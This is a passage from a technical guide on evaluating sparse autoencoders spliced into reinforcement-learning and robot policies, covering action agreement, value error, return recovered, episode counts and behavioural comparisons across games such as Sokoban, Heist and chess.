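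A typical robot action has seven numbers: three for movement, three for rotation and one for the gripper. A single squared error over all seven can still be misleading because they have different units, and an error of 0.05 may be trivial in one and ruinous in another. It's better to report each error separately, divided by the standard deviation of that number in the original agent's recorded actions. The gripper usually just opens or closes, so it's better to report how often the actions agree than the distance between them.

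Papers on robot policies often report cosine similarity, which ignores how far the arm moves. It can also be too harsh when the robot is nearly still, because a change of a fraction of a millimetre can reverse the direction. Including the gripper command can distort the score too. If the original action moves the arm 0.1 to the right with a gripper command of 1, and the spliced policy moves it 0.1 to the left with the same gripper command, the cosine similarity is 0.98 even though the arm goes the wrong way.

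Decisions based on cosine similarity can also depend heavily on how the tester treats close calls. When Grant and colleagues injected activations from one task into a robot doing another, they used cosine similarity to decide which task the robot's actions resembled more. They left out steps where the two similarities differed by 0.05 or less, which removed 0.3% of steps for π0.5 but 60% for X-VLA. X-VLA followed the injected task in 99.8% of the remaining steps, but in 39.5% of all steps. Any score that leaves out close calls should come with the share of states it leaves out.

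### Policies that turn noise into a plan

Flow-matching and diffusion policies don't output the probability of the plans they produce. In principle, one can compute it by tracking how each refinement pass stretches or squeezes the space of possible plans. But a π0.5 plan has 50 movements of seven numbers each, and doing this for 350 numbers at every recorded state takes a lot of computation.

A practical substitute is to draw perhaps 20 noise samples per state, run both networks from each sample and measure the distance between the two resulting plans, number by number. Dividing this by the typical distance between two plans the original network makes from different noise puts the result on a scale where 0.1 means that splicing changes the plan by a tenth as much as fresh noise does. If the robot carries out only the first ten movements before planning again, the distances should include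 only those ten.

This method can overstate the damage. Suppose there is an obstacle straight ahead, and half of the noise samples lead the original to the left of it and half to the right. If splicing swaps which samples go which way, every pair of plans is far apart, although the robot would choose each side as often as before. To check for this, the tester can compare the two collections of plans as a whole with the energy distance:

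2 E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

Here X and X′ are independent plans from the original policy, Y and Y′ are independent plans from the spliced policy, and E means the average over many draws. The energy distance is zero only if both policies produce the same distribution of plans. For example, suppose a plan is −1 if it passes an obstacle on the left, 1 if it passes on the right, and 0 if it drives straight at the obstacle. If both policies choose each side half the time, all three averages are 1 and the energy distance is 0. If the spliced policy always drives straight at the obstacle instead, the energy distance is 1. Comparing the policies' average plans would miss this failure, because the original's average is also 0.

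### When a small error becomes a jump

For each number in an action, OpenVLA scores each of its 256 bins and picks the one with the highest score. Rounding to the nearest bin would be fairly harmless. If the range runs from −1 to 1, each bin is about 0.008 wide, so a small error could move the output by only a bin or so.

Picking the highest-scoring bin is riskier, because the top two bins may not be neighbours. Suppose the robot could pass an object on either side, and the top scores are 4.00 for bin 60 (a command of −0.53) and 3.98 for bin 195 (+0.53). If splicing lowers the first score by 0.03, the command jumps from −0.53 to +0.53, more than half of the full range, yet KL stays close to zero because the probabilities barely change. A network that outputs the number directly would usually shift it only slightly after such a small error, although its original output might already have been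 a bad compromise between the two sides.

OpenVLA feeds each chosen bin back in, so one jump can also change the rest of the action. Grant and colleagues say these two effects are why splicing made OpenVLA fail at nearly every layer.

Measuring exact agreement on bins can make an SAE look worse than it is. If each of the seven bins matches 95% of the time and the misses are independent, the whole action matches only 70% of the time, even if every miss is off by just one bin. Converting the bins back into movements before measuring the distance avoids this. The tester can then report the share of actions that are off by more than, say, ten bins.

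### Steps that matter and steps that don't

All of these scores average over every recorded state, including those where a wrong move does little harm, such as the maze's corridors. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives another example from Pong, where a wrong move can lose the point when the ball is close to the paddle but hardly matters when it is far away.

*CARL* (2025) measured how much the choice of action affects the reward in different states, using a language-model agent that looks things up on websites. At each state it sampled different actions from the agent, let the agent finish the task without further randomness, and recorded how much the final reward varied. In over half of the states, the action made almost no difference. In around 10%, the standard deviation of the reward was above 0.4.

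Scoring the important states separately would help, but they are hard to identify from the original policy alone. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) calls a state routine if every action the policy might take there leads to the same distribution of returns. This definition works for training, which is the paper's purpose, but not for a splicing test. A greedy policy might take only one action in each state, which would make every state routine, even one at the edge of a cliff. A splicing test needs to check whether the spliced policy's action is as good as the original's. *CARL*'s method has a similar limitation, because it rarely tries actions that the original policy avoids.

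An approach that takes less computation is to treat states where one logit is much larger than the others as critical. *Crafting Desirable Climate Trajectories with RL Explored Socio-Environmental Simulations* (2024) plots these differences over 1,000 episodes instead of choosing a cut-off, since any cut-off is arbitrary. It also notes that the approach needs a training method that rewards some randomness. Otherwise, the policy can become almost certain of its action in every state. Even with such training, a large difference shows only that the network is confident. For example, the maze player may be very confident about moving down a corridor even if that state isn't critical.

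Near-ties cause the opposite problem, because a changed action can look like an error when it isn't one. The agent in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* plays a game in which it sorts objects into buckets by a hidden rule. It first learned from moves that a script had generated. By the end of that stage, it matched the script's exact move only 43.6% of the time, although it picked a valid object 99.97% of the time. Often several objects were equally good to move next. Its choice of bucket matched the script's 57.6% of the time, but that figure also mixes real mistakes with equally good moves, because a different object may belong in a different bucket. The same problem can arise in a comparison with the original network when two objects are nearly tied.

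Splitting agreement by how far the original agent's top action leads its second choice shows whether the changed actions were near-ties. If nearly all the changes fall in the quarter of states with the smallest lead, the SAE is mostly changing choices that were already close. Changes in states with a large lead are more worrying because they require a bigger error.

The tester should also split the results by phase of the episode. When Grant and colleagues switched off SAE features in the robot policy GR00T N1.5 only early in an episode, the success rate fell by 29.7 points, compared with 30.5 when they switched them off throughout. Switching them off only in the middle or only near the end lowered it by about 14 points. The policy π0.5 was most sensitive to changes in its features while the arm was carrying the object. These experiments edited features rather than testing plain reconstructions,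 but they suggest that the same average error can do very different amounts of damage depending on when it occurs. Events such as the gripper closing mark phases better than step numbers do, because some episodes take longer than others.

Finally, an average can hide a few bad states. For example, suppose 1,000 recorded states come from 20 episodes of 50 steps, and the KL is 0.001 nats in 990 of them and 3 nats in the other ten. The average is only about 0.03 nats, but if each of the ten bad states is in a different episode, half of the episodes contain one. Reporting the distribution of the highest KL in each episode would reveal this. Longer episodes have more chances to contain a bad step, so comparisons between SAEs should use the same recordings. Error bars should come from resampling whole episodes, since neighbouring steps are so similar.

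Looking at the worst states directly is also useful. If most of them show the mouse at a decision square, the SAE may be damaging the choices that matter most. The tester can ignore states that show Ms. Pacman's death animation.

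## Value-estimate error and the cost of a changed action

Action agreement and KL divergence measure how much splicing changes an agent's choices, but a changed choice may make no difference or lose the game. Many agents also estimate future return, and a tester can use those estimates to judge how much return a changed action loses. An SAE can distort the estimates too, so they need a separate test.

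### Two estimates and one return

Suppose the mouse is a few squares from the cheese. The intact network gives a value estimate of V(s) = 9.5, and with a reconstruction spliced in it gives V̂(s) = 9.4, an error of only −0.1. If the same reconstruction also changes the most likely action to "do nothing", the mouse gets stuck, as in the earlier example, and the return is 0. The value error doesn't reflect this loss because PPO trained the value output to predict the original policy's return, and nobody retrained it after the splice.

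Conversely, the value estimate could drop to 3 while the mouse walks to the cheese and earns 10, because its moves come from the action probabilities.

The original estimate may also be wrong. Q-learning tends to overestimate because it repeatedly takes the maximum of noisy estimates. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) compared several Q-networks along one episode of the Atari game Space Invaders, and the networks trained with its modified updates gave lower and more realistic values than the standard one. Comparing V̂ with the return therefore mixes the SAE's error with the original network's. A tester should compare V̂ with V to judge the SAE, and must let the spliced policy play to find out what return it earns.

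### Measuring the value error

Write Δ(s) = V̂(s) − V(s) for the value error in state s. Over N recorded states, the usual summaries are

mean absolute error = (1/N) Σ |Δ(s)|

signed error = (1/N) Σ Δ(s)

worst-case error = max |Δ(s)|

If the error is +1 in half of the states and −1 in the other half, the mean signed error is 0 and the mean absolute error is 1. If the error is +1 everywhere, both means are 1, but the network still ranks the states in the same order. The worst-case error covers only the recorded states, and the spliced policy may reach states where the error is larger. For a Q-network, the same formulas apply to each action's Q-value.

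An error of 0.5 could be large or trivial, so it needs a scale. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the returns still to come from the recorded states shows whether the network can still distinguish good states from bad ones, while dividing it by the action gap shows whether the network can still distinguish good actions from bad ones. The two results can be very different. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) reports an average action gap of about 0.04 and an average state value of about 15 in the Atari game Seaquest. An error of 0.15 would be 1% of that value but almost four times the gap. Gaps this small are common in Atari games because an agent typically chooses again after four frames, a fifteenth of a second, and can often make up for a poor choice.

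An error that all the actions share doesn't affect the choice between them, however large it is. Wang and colleagues' dueling network has one branch that estimates the value of the state, which all the actions share, and another that estimates how much better or worse each action is. In the racing game Enduro, the state-value branch responded to the road and the horizon, where new cars appear, while the action branch responded mainly when a car was directly ahead. If an SAE in the layers below both branches lost the distant cars, it could spoil the state values and barely affect the steering, but losing the car directly ahead could cause a crash.

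### When a value error changes the action

As explained earlier, if splicing changes no Q-value in a state by more than δ, the greedy action can change only where the action gap is at most 2δ. For the original best action a* and any other action b, this follows from

Q̂(a*) − Q̂(b) ≥ (Q(a*) − δ) − (Q(b) + δ) = Q(a*) − Q(b) − 2δ

The difference Q(a*) − Q(b) is at least as large as the gap, so a* still wins if the gap is more than 2δ.

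With Q-values of 5.0 and 4.7, for instance, the gap is 0.3. If δ is 0.1, the worst case is 4.9 against 4.8, and the agent acts as before. If δ is 0.2, the Q-values could become 4.8 and 4.9, which would change the action. But splicing might instead raise both by 0.2, which would leave the action the same. A sharper test replaces 2δ with the difference between the largest and smallest changes across the Q-values, which is 0 when they all rise by the same amount.

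When the action changes, δ also limits the loss in Q-value. The inequality above shows that the spliced policy can only switch to an action whose original Q-value is within 2δ of the best. The average loss per recorded state is therefore at most 2δ times the share of states with gaps of 2δ or less. If δ is 0.05 and 20% of states have gaps of at most 0.1, the average loss is at most 0.02.

In *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration*, Farahmand, Precup and colleagues (2014) describe the same trade-off, in which a larger gap makes a mistake less likely but increases the loss it causes. For agents with two actions, they assume that the share of states with a gap between 0 and ε is at most cε^ζ, where the constants c and ζ depend on the task. Combined with the limit above, this assumption gives an average loss of at most c(2δ)^(1+ζ). If ζ is 1, halving the value error δ cuts this limit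 to a quarter.

These losses are for an agent that makes one mistake and then returns to the original policy, but a spliced policy may not return to it. Bellemare and colleagues give an example in which an agent can eat cake or abstain. Eating earns a reward of 1 but has a 50% chance of moving the agent permanently to a bad state. They set the penalty so that eating once and abstaining ever after is worse than always abstaining by a small amount ε. If an error raises the Q-value of eating by slightly more than ε, the greedy agent eats. As long as it avoids the bad state, it faces the same choice with the same Q-values and eats again. Its total loss is ε / (1 − γ/2), where γ is the discount factor, which is nearly 2ε when γ is close to 1. The maze player that gets stuck doing nothing loses much more, because it never collects the reward of 10, whereas doing nothing once would only delay the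 cheese by a step.

### Errors that the output layer ignores

A large reconstruction error can leave every Q-value unchanged. In many Q-networks the last step is linear, Q = Wh + c, where h is the activation of the last hidden layer, W is a matrix of weights and c is a fixed offset. Replacing h with the reconstruction h − e changes the Q-values by

ΔQ = W(h − e) − Wh = −We

Any part of e that W maps to zero has no effect on the Q-values. Suppose h is (2.0, 1.9, 10) and the two Q-values are its first two numbers. An SAE that returns (2.0, 1.9, 7) has a squared error of 9 but leaves both Q-values unchanged. If the SAE instead returns (1.9, 2.0, 10), the squared error is only 0.02, but the two Q-values are swapped and the action changes.

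The Ms. Pacman network that DuPlessie studied has 512 units in its last hidden layer and nine actions, so W has nine rows and 512 columns. Its rank is at most nine, so there are at least 503 independent directions in which an error has no effect on any Q-value. If the SAE's error were spread evenly over all directions, less than 2% of its squared length would fall in the nine that affect Q-values. A real SAE's error could fall mostly inside or mostly outside those nine. Explained variance doesn't show which, but the product We does, and computing it takes one matrix multiplication per frame.

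The linear output layer also makes it easy to work out what each feature does. A feature with activation z_i and direction d_i adds z_i W d_i to the Q-values, so its effect varies in size but not in pattern. In a follow-up, *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness*, DuPlessie trained 24 of these networks, with average scores from 358 to 2,411 points, and an SAE of the same design as before for each. One feature fires most strongly when the player leaves the bottom-right corner after picking up a power-up, and it discourages moving down or right. Another feature encourages moving up and to the right in some frames, but in others it encourages moving right and weakly discourages moving up. A linear output layer can't produce two patterns from one feature. One possible explanation is that this SAE was on the earlier of the network's two 512-unit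 hidden layers, where the count of 503 would not apply.

In 17 of the 24 SAEs, fewer than 512 features ever fired during 2,500 test games. Such an SAE can't reproduce every possible activation of a 512-unit layer, but it could still get all nine Q-values right, since that takes only nine suitable directions. DuPlessie also found that the original networks tended to score best when their SAEs had a moderate number of live features, with a quadratic curve explaining 33% of the variation in scores (p = 0.015). This doesn't show how well the networks would play on the reconstructions. DuPlessie writes that the SAEs model the layer "extremely well" but gives no error figure. Neither this study nor the first reports any splicing test of value error, action agreement or game score.

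Earlier layers have no fixed set of harmless directions, because the network between them and the Q-values is not linear. For a small error e, ΔQ is roughly −Je, where J holds the derivatives of the Q-values with respect to the activations. But J differs from state to state, so it is simpler to run the spliced network and compare the Q-values.

Language models provide direct evidence that outputs can stay nearly the same when the reconstruction is poor. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the small language model GPT-2 to preserve its output probabilities instead of its activations. One of these SAEs raised the model's loss by 0.144, almost the same as an ordinary SAE's 0.145, and used 27.5 active features per token instead of 69.4, but its errors in the later layers were much larger.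 The researchers worried that the model running on reconstructions might be reaching the same outputs through different computations, so they also trained SAEs with a penalty on errors in later layers. One of those used 36.8 active features per token, raised the loss by 0.125 and had errors in the final layers close to the ordinary SAE's.

Training an agent's SAE only to keep We small would have a similar drawback. In the Ms. Pacman network, the SAE could discard everything in the other 503 directions, including information that the layer represents but the Q-values don't use. One compromise is to add an output term to the ordinary loss. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* does this with a weight of 0.1, but its output term relies on the newly trained layer described earlier. Passing the reconstruction through the agent's own output layers instead would train the SAE on the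 quantity that a splicing test measures.

### Weighting disagreements by lost value

Researchers who replace neural networks with simpler policies have a similar problem, because a copy can match the original nearly everywhere and still fail. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, designed a method called VIPER that trains a decision tree to imitate a network. It scores a disagreement by the value it loses:

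ℓ(s) = Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, π̂(s))

For a splicing test, π(s) is the original action and π̂(s) the spliced one. Both Q-values have to come from the original network, because the spliced action always has the highest Q-value in a spliced Q-network. The loss is 0 when the actions match and small when they are nearly equally good. Weighting every change by the action gap would be less accurate, because the new action may be much worse than the second-best. With Q-values of 5, 4.9 and 0, the gap is 0.1, but switching from the first action to the third gives a loss of 5.

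Bastani and colleagues use an artificial task to show how misleading unweighted agreement can be. In a ten-move version, the best policy walks left and turns down just before the end, for a reward of 30. A policy that misses only the turn agrees with the best policy on nine moves but earns nothing, while one that walks right agrees on only one move and earns 29.5.

For an agent that samples its actions, the expected loss in a state is

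ℓ(s) = Σ (π(a) − π̂(a)) Q(s, a)

The expected loss from splicing in the reconstruction is at most the total variation distance between the original and spliced action distributions, times the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values. If splicing moves 2% of the probability and the Q-values span 5 points, the expected loss is no more than 0.1 points.

To train its trees, VIPER samples each state with a probability proportional to the highest Q-value there minus the lowest, which is how much the worst action would lose. This gap can also help a tester find critical states, such as the edge of a cliff, even if the agent never steps off, although Q-values are less reliable for actions the agent rarely tries. In Atari Pong, with seven numbers describing the ball and paddle in place of the picture, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score, while a method that counted all disagreements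 equally needed 7,967. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* attributes the difference to accuracy in critical states, which seems likely, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) later showed that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance, but this doesn't count against using its loss as a measure.

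Many agents, including the maze player, have no Q-values. For these agents, VIPER instead uses log π(a), the logarithm of the original policy's probability for each action. If the original policy gives its own action a probability of 0.9 and the spliced policy's action 0.05, the loss is log(0.9/0.05), or about 2.9. This is justified for policies trained to earn reward while keeping their actions random. For other policies, it mainly measures the original policy's confidence. If a simulator is available, it is better to take each action once and add the immediate reward to the original network's discounted value estimate of the next state.

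Averaging ℓ(s) over recorded states gives the return typically lost by changing one action. This average differs from the return that the spliced policy loses over an episode, which depends on the states that the spliced policy visits, by the performance difference lemma.

### When the value estimate affects play

In a Q-network, the value estimates determine every action. Other networks have a separate value output, and whether it affects the action depends on how the network is run. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a chess network that can play in two ways. It can choose the move with the highest probability in its policy output, or it can try each legal move and choose the one that leads to the best value estimate. The first method reached a chess rating of 2374 and solved 93.5% of a set of puzzles. The second reached 2466 and solved 97.2%, but used about 20 times the computation. A value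 error can change the move only under the second method, where the 2δ condition applies to the gap between the value estimates of the two best resulting positions.

Chess engines usually combine both outputs in a search. In Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, the policy output guides which moves the search explores and the value output scores the positions it reaches, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains. Most of those positions never occur in the game, so a tester who records only positions from finished games will miss many of the states in which a value error can change the move. The two outputs share one transformer, according to *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), so a single splice can disturb both. The value output consists of probabilities of winning, drawing and losing. Comparing all three can reveal errors that the expected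 score hides, because a certain draw has the same expected score as an even chance of winning or losing.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, trained sparse replacements for the attention and MLP parts of a Leela network. In the last layer, they found one feature that fires mostly in positions the network rates as nearly won and another that fires mostly in positions it rates as nearly lost. They studied the policy output and checked the replacements with reconstruction measures; explained variance was above 0.6 in every layer. Their results don't show how well the replacements would preserve the value estimates in a search.

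The maze player is an actor-critic agent, with one output that chooses actions and another that estimates value to help with training. The value output has no effect on the agent's moves after training, but its error is still worth reporting because it can reveal losses that do not change the actions. In a long corridor, the right move is the same whether the cheese is three squares away or thirty. An SAE that lost the distance could still have perfect action agreement there, but the value estimate would no longer rise as the mouse approached the cheese. This matters for using the SAE's features to explain what the network predicts, or for resuming training with the SAE in place. A low value error is weaker evidence about the rest of the layer. If the value output is a linear function of the last hidden layer, it depends on only one direction in that layer, and an SAE could preserve that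 direction and lose almost everything else.

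## Measuring return under the spliced policy

A closed-loop test of return runs the spliced policy and the original for whole episodes and compares their average returns. The result depends on which score counts as total failure, how many episodes each policy plays, and how hard the levels are.

### Return recovered

Write J_original and J_spliced for the average returns of the two policies, and J_floor for the average return of something that should do badly. Loss recovered, the language-model measure, then has a direct counterpart:

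return recovered = (J_spliced − J_floor) / (J_original − J_floor)

The result is 100% if splicing leaves the return unchanged and 0% if splicing lowers it to the floor. On a pass-or-fail task, J is the success rate. Jin and colleagues report J_spliced itself, without using a floor, and call it behavioral fidelity.

Suppose the maze player earns 9.0 on average with its own activations and 8.5 with reconstructions. The same half-point loss gives three different figures:

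| Floor | J_floor | Return recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero reward | 0 | 94% |
| Random moves | 3.0 | 92% |
| Zeroed layer | 7.0 | 75% |

Random moves make a good floor for comparing layers because their score doesn't depend on where the splice is. Zeroing the layer suits the narrower question of how much of that layer's own contribution the SAE preserves, but it makes the result sensitive to small errors when the agent hardly needs the layer. In the table, the zeroed-layer floor leaves a range of only 2 points, so an error of 0.3 in J_spliced would move the result by 15 percentage points.

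Zero reward isn't a floor in games with penalties, because return can be negative. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, every step subtracts a little reward. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) studies a network called DRC(3,3) that solves 76.6% of medium-difficulty levels, with an average return of 4.52. Early in training, it solved 47.9% of them, with an average return of −0.98. If a splice reduced the trained network to that early performance, return recovered would be −22% with a floor of zero, even though the agent would still solve almost half of the levels. With a hypothetical floor of −12, return recovered would be 67%.

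The score can validly fall below 0% or rise above 100%, because a spliced policy can do worse than the floor or better than the original. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), which uses the language-model version of the score on a network trained on the board game Othello, notes that a score anchored to a zeroed activation is not limited to that range. The simplest way to keep the ratio from misleading readers is to print the three averages next to it. A tester can also report the drop in average return, J_original − J_spliced, which needs no floor. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the equivalent for language models, the rise in next-token loss, and calls it the "splice cost".

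### Running the comparison

Both policies should play the same list of levels, with the same random seeds, the same step limit and the same rule for choosing actions. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) keeps most of these settings constant for its Sokoban networks. Each network plays 1,000 test levels, always takes its most likely action and gets at most 120 steps per level.

The result of a splicing test can depend on whether the agent samples its actions or always takes the most probable one. In a maze, an agent that samples will usually get out of places where a greedy agent stays stuck, so the same SAE could fail with greedy play and pass with sampling. The tester should choose actions the way the agent is normally run, and report which method that is.

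*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* reports results as a mean and standard deviation over three training seeds, such as 92.7 ± 1.0% for one design and 86.0 ± 3.7% for another. The standard deviation measures how much separately trained agents differ. A splicing test keeps the agent fixed, so its uncertainty comes from the episodes and from the SAE's own training run. Testers can measure the variation between SAE training runs by training several SAEs per layer and reporting each one's results separately, because pooling their episodes could hide one SAE that fails.

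Averages over layers or tasks can hide failures in the same way. An average success rate of 80% over five layers could mean 80% at each, or 100% at four and 0% at the fifth.

### How many episodes

Suppose the original agent succeeds in 90% of episodes and the spliced policy in 85%. If the two play separate sets of episodes, the number each must play is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

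Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For success rates of 0.90 and 0.85, the sum in square brackets is 0.2175 and the squared difference is 0.0025, so n is about 680 per policy. Halving the difference to 2.5 percentage points raises n to about 2,500.

With 50 episodes per policy, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±13 points, so a tester who observed a five-point drop could not rule out a large loss or even a gain. Results from very short tests can also look more impressive than they are. The chess network that Lin and colleagues studied, running without search and with nothing spliced in, won all five of its games against a strong amateur. Any policy that wins only 55% of its games will still win five in a row 5% of the time.

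To claim that an SAE preserves return, the tester should decide beforehand how large a loss would be acceptable, then check that the whole interval for the change in return stays within that margin. Failing to find a difference isn't enough, because a small test will miss most differences. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, ran a test of this kind on Maia-2, a chess network that predicts the moves of human players at different skill levels. After strengthening some SAE features, they measured how well simple classifiers could still detect chess concepts in the activations. Accuracy rose by 0.86 points, with a 90% interval from 0.73 to 0.98. The interval excludes zero, so they did detect a change, but it lies entirely within their margin of one point either way.

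Meeting the same standard for success rates requires many episodes. If both policies truly succeed 90% of the time, showing that splicing lowers the success rate by less than three percentage points takes about 1,240 episodes per policy, even with a 90% confidence interval and only 80% statistical power.

### What pairing saves

When both policies play the same levels with the same seeds, the tester can compare them level by level. An easy level that both solve, or an impossible one that both fail, then adds no noise to the difference. Let b be the share of levels that only the original solves and c the share that only the spliced policy solves. The success rates differ by b − c, and the number of pairs needed is about

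n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

If b is 6% and c is 1%, the difference is again five points, but about 210 pairs are enough, compared with 680 episodes per policy without pairing.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports such a comparison, though the change to the agent wasn't an SAE. The agent, DRC(3,3), waited for six steps at the start of each level while its memory kept updating. Of all levels, 6.9% went from failed to solved and 2.2% went from solved to failed, a net gain of 4.6 points. By the formulas above, detecting that gain takes about 320 pairs, or about 1,200 episodes per policy without pairing.

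Pairing saves fewer games when one different action changes everything that follows. DuPlessie says the enemies in Ms. Pacman start out the same way in every game, but their later movements depend unpredictably on the player's past actions. DuPlessie's tests also repeat the previous action 25% of the time, whatever the network chooses. The tester can make both policies repeat on the same steps. But once the reconstruction changes one move, the enemies move differently too, and the rest of the two games may be little more alike than any two games. If the outcomes become fully independent, b is 13.5% and c is 8.5% in the 90% versus 85% example, and the formula again gives about 680 pairs. Pairing is still valid in that case, but it no longer reduces the number of games needed.

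More of the benefit remains in games with no moving enemies. Two runs of the maze player stay identical until an action changes, and even after a detour, the walls and cheese are the same in both.

### The Heist study

Researchers at the University of Cape Town measured performance under splicing in Heist, a game similar to the maze. The agent collects up to three keys, always in the order blue, green and red, to open locks on the way to a gem. The team used PPO to train a small network with five convolutional layers for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of generated levels. Taking the gem earns a reward of 10, and the network's average reward reached 9.99.

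The same channels (grids of activations) responded to all three keys and to the gem, but at different strengths. The team wanted to know whether this was superposition, which an SAE might undo by giving each object its own features. They trained SAEs on the third and fourth convolutional layers, encoding each grid position separately, with four times as many features as channels. They trained five SAEs per layer to check that the results didn't depend on a single training run. The SAEs explained close to 100% of the variance and recovered 102% of task performance at the third layer and 99.6% at the fourth, but their features still didn't specialise in individual objects. When the team set a single feature to different values at one spot in the maze, the agent often headed for different objects.

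The high scores support the team's conclusion, because a poor dictionary might have missed the specialised features. But a dictionary can also score well without separating the activations into meaningful features. An SAE needs only 2n features to copy n numbers exactly, one for the positive part of each number and one for the negative part, and these SAEs had 4n. A sparsity penalty discourages such copying, but a weak one may not prevent it, so return recovered means little unless the average number of active features is also reported.

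The 102% is odd because the agent scored 9.99, and even flawless play would be only 100.1% of that. For 102% to be possible with a floor of zero, the original agent must have averaged 9.8 or less in the comparison. With a higher floor, its average could have been somewhat closer to 10. Perhaps the original played harder levels than during training, or task performance included something besides reward, such as speed. The team's summary gives neither the floor nor the number of episodes, so the figure is good evidence that splicing did no great harm but weak evidence that it helped.

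### Scores above 100%

The most ordinary explanation for a score slightly above 100% is chance. If two policies both succeed 95% of the time and each plays 200 separate episodes, the first policy's measured success rate will be at least 102% of the second's about one time in five.

The choice of test cases can have the same effect. Jiao and colleagues selected positions in which Maia-2 blunders when it imitates weak players and finds the best move when it imitates strong ones. As a control, they strengthened randomly chosen SAE features and wrote the decoder's output into the network. The blunder rate fell from 52.5% to 47.3%, and accuracy at the lowest skill levels rose from 14.4% to 16.3%. Random features are unlikely to encode better chess moves. At the lowest setting, Maia-2 already blundered in every selected position, so a disturbance that changed its move could not make the result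 worse. A tester who picks levels that the original agent failed will see the same illusory improvement, while picking levels that it solved will make the SAE look worse than it is.

A spliced policy can also outperform the original agent. DRC(3,3) sometimes gets stuck on a Sokoban level, repeatedly pushing one box onto a target, removing it and putting another there. A small reconstruction error might break this loop and let the agent finish. The maze agent's return could also rise if the reconstruction loses its tendency to seek the corner. If the aim is to explain the original agent, a return that is reliably 110% of the original needs as much investigation as one that is reliably 90%.

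### Levels that are too easy or too hard

When an agent scores near its maximum, a small drop in return can mean a large increase in failures. If the Heist agent's success rate fell from 99.9% to 99.5%, return recovered would still be 99.6% with a floor of zero, but the agent would fail five times as often.

Testing only on easy levels can hide a difference between two policies. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* compares DRC(3,3) with a ResNet, a network without memory, after the same amount of training. DRC(3,3) solved 99.3% of the standard test levels and the ResNet solved 97.9%. On the medium-difficulty levels, the rates were 76.6% and 59.4%. If the ResNet were the spliced policy and the floor were zero, the return recovered, calculated from success rates, would be 98.6% on the standard levels and 77.5% on the medium-difficulty levels.

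Levels can also be too hard. The same study tried DRC(3,3) on puzzle collections made for people. The agent solved 87% of one collection for children and none of the 50 levels in another. A spliced policy would probably score zero on those 50 levels too, whether or not the SAE had destroyed most of the agent's skill. The most useful levels are those that the original agent solves often but not always. Choosing them by a label such as "medium", or from separate trial runs, avoids the selection effect in the chess example.

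### Equal return, different behaviour

Two policies can earn the same return in different ways. The Kempner Institute's *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* makes this point about agents in general. Average reward was a fair description of behaviour in older tasks because only one strategy could earn a high reward, but in more open-ended tasks more than one can.

Reward doesn't measure which object the Heist agent takes first. The Cape Town team built a maze with four arms, no locks and a different object in each arm, so that the agent could go straight to the gem. It still took the blue key first 93% of the time. When the team added a constant to every activation in one layer, the agent took the green key first in up to 94% of runs and still found its way around. An SAE that introduced a similar shift could leave the success rate unchanged while reversing the agent's preference. Counting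 how often the agent takes each object first, with and without the splice, would reveal this.

For routes in general, the tester can measure how much time each policy spends in each part of the environment. If d(s) is the share of steps that the original spends on square s, and d̂(s) the share for the spliced policy, the difference is

½ Σ |d(s) − d̂(s)|

The total variation distance can also compare the places the two policies visit instead of the actions they choose. Suppose a maze has two equally long routes to the cheese that share only their start and end. If the original policy always goes left and the spliced policy always goes right, their returns are identical but the distance is close to 1. Two batches of episodes from the same sampling policy also differ a little by chance, so the tester should compare two batches from the original policy to see how large a distance is normal.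 The tester should calculate the distance separately for each maze, because combining many mazes can cancel the differences.

This measure doesn't account for order, so it can't detect when the agent visits the same squares in a different sequence. In a game with several subgoals, the tester can record the order in which the agent completes them.

Time to finish is another useful comparison. The maze player receives 10 whether it takes 20 steps or 200, so its undiscounted return can stay the same even if the splice slows it down. In Sokoban, the step penalty lowers the return for slow solutions, but the success rate doesn't distinguish them from fast ones. DRC(3,3) solved 74.4% of levels both with and without six extra thinking steps. On about a third of these levels, the extra steps changed its return, usually for the better.

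Averaging the time over solved levels alone can mislead. If the original policy solves an easy level in 20 steps and a hard one in 80, its average is 50. A spliced policy that solves the easy level in 25 steps and fails the hard one averages 25, so it looks twice as fast. Plotting the share of all levels solved by each step avoids this error because it includes the levels the policy fails.

### Tests on chess, Othello and Sokoban

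Most SAE studies of game-playing networks don't test how the network plays when it runs on the SAE's reconstructions. The Sokoban team trained SAEs on DRC(3,3)'s memory, treating the 32 numbers at each square as one vector. They kept SAEs that explained more than 90% of the variance and had readable features, but they didn't report how many levels the network solves with an SAE spliced in. That test would be especially informative because the reconstruction errors would enter the agent's memory. The SAE features were also less useful than expected, as those that signal the agent's next move did so less accurately than single channels in the original network.

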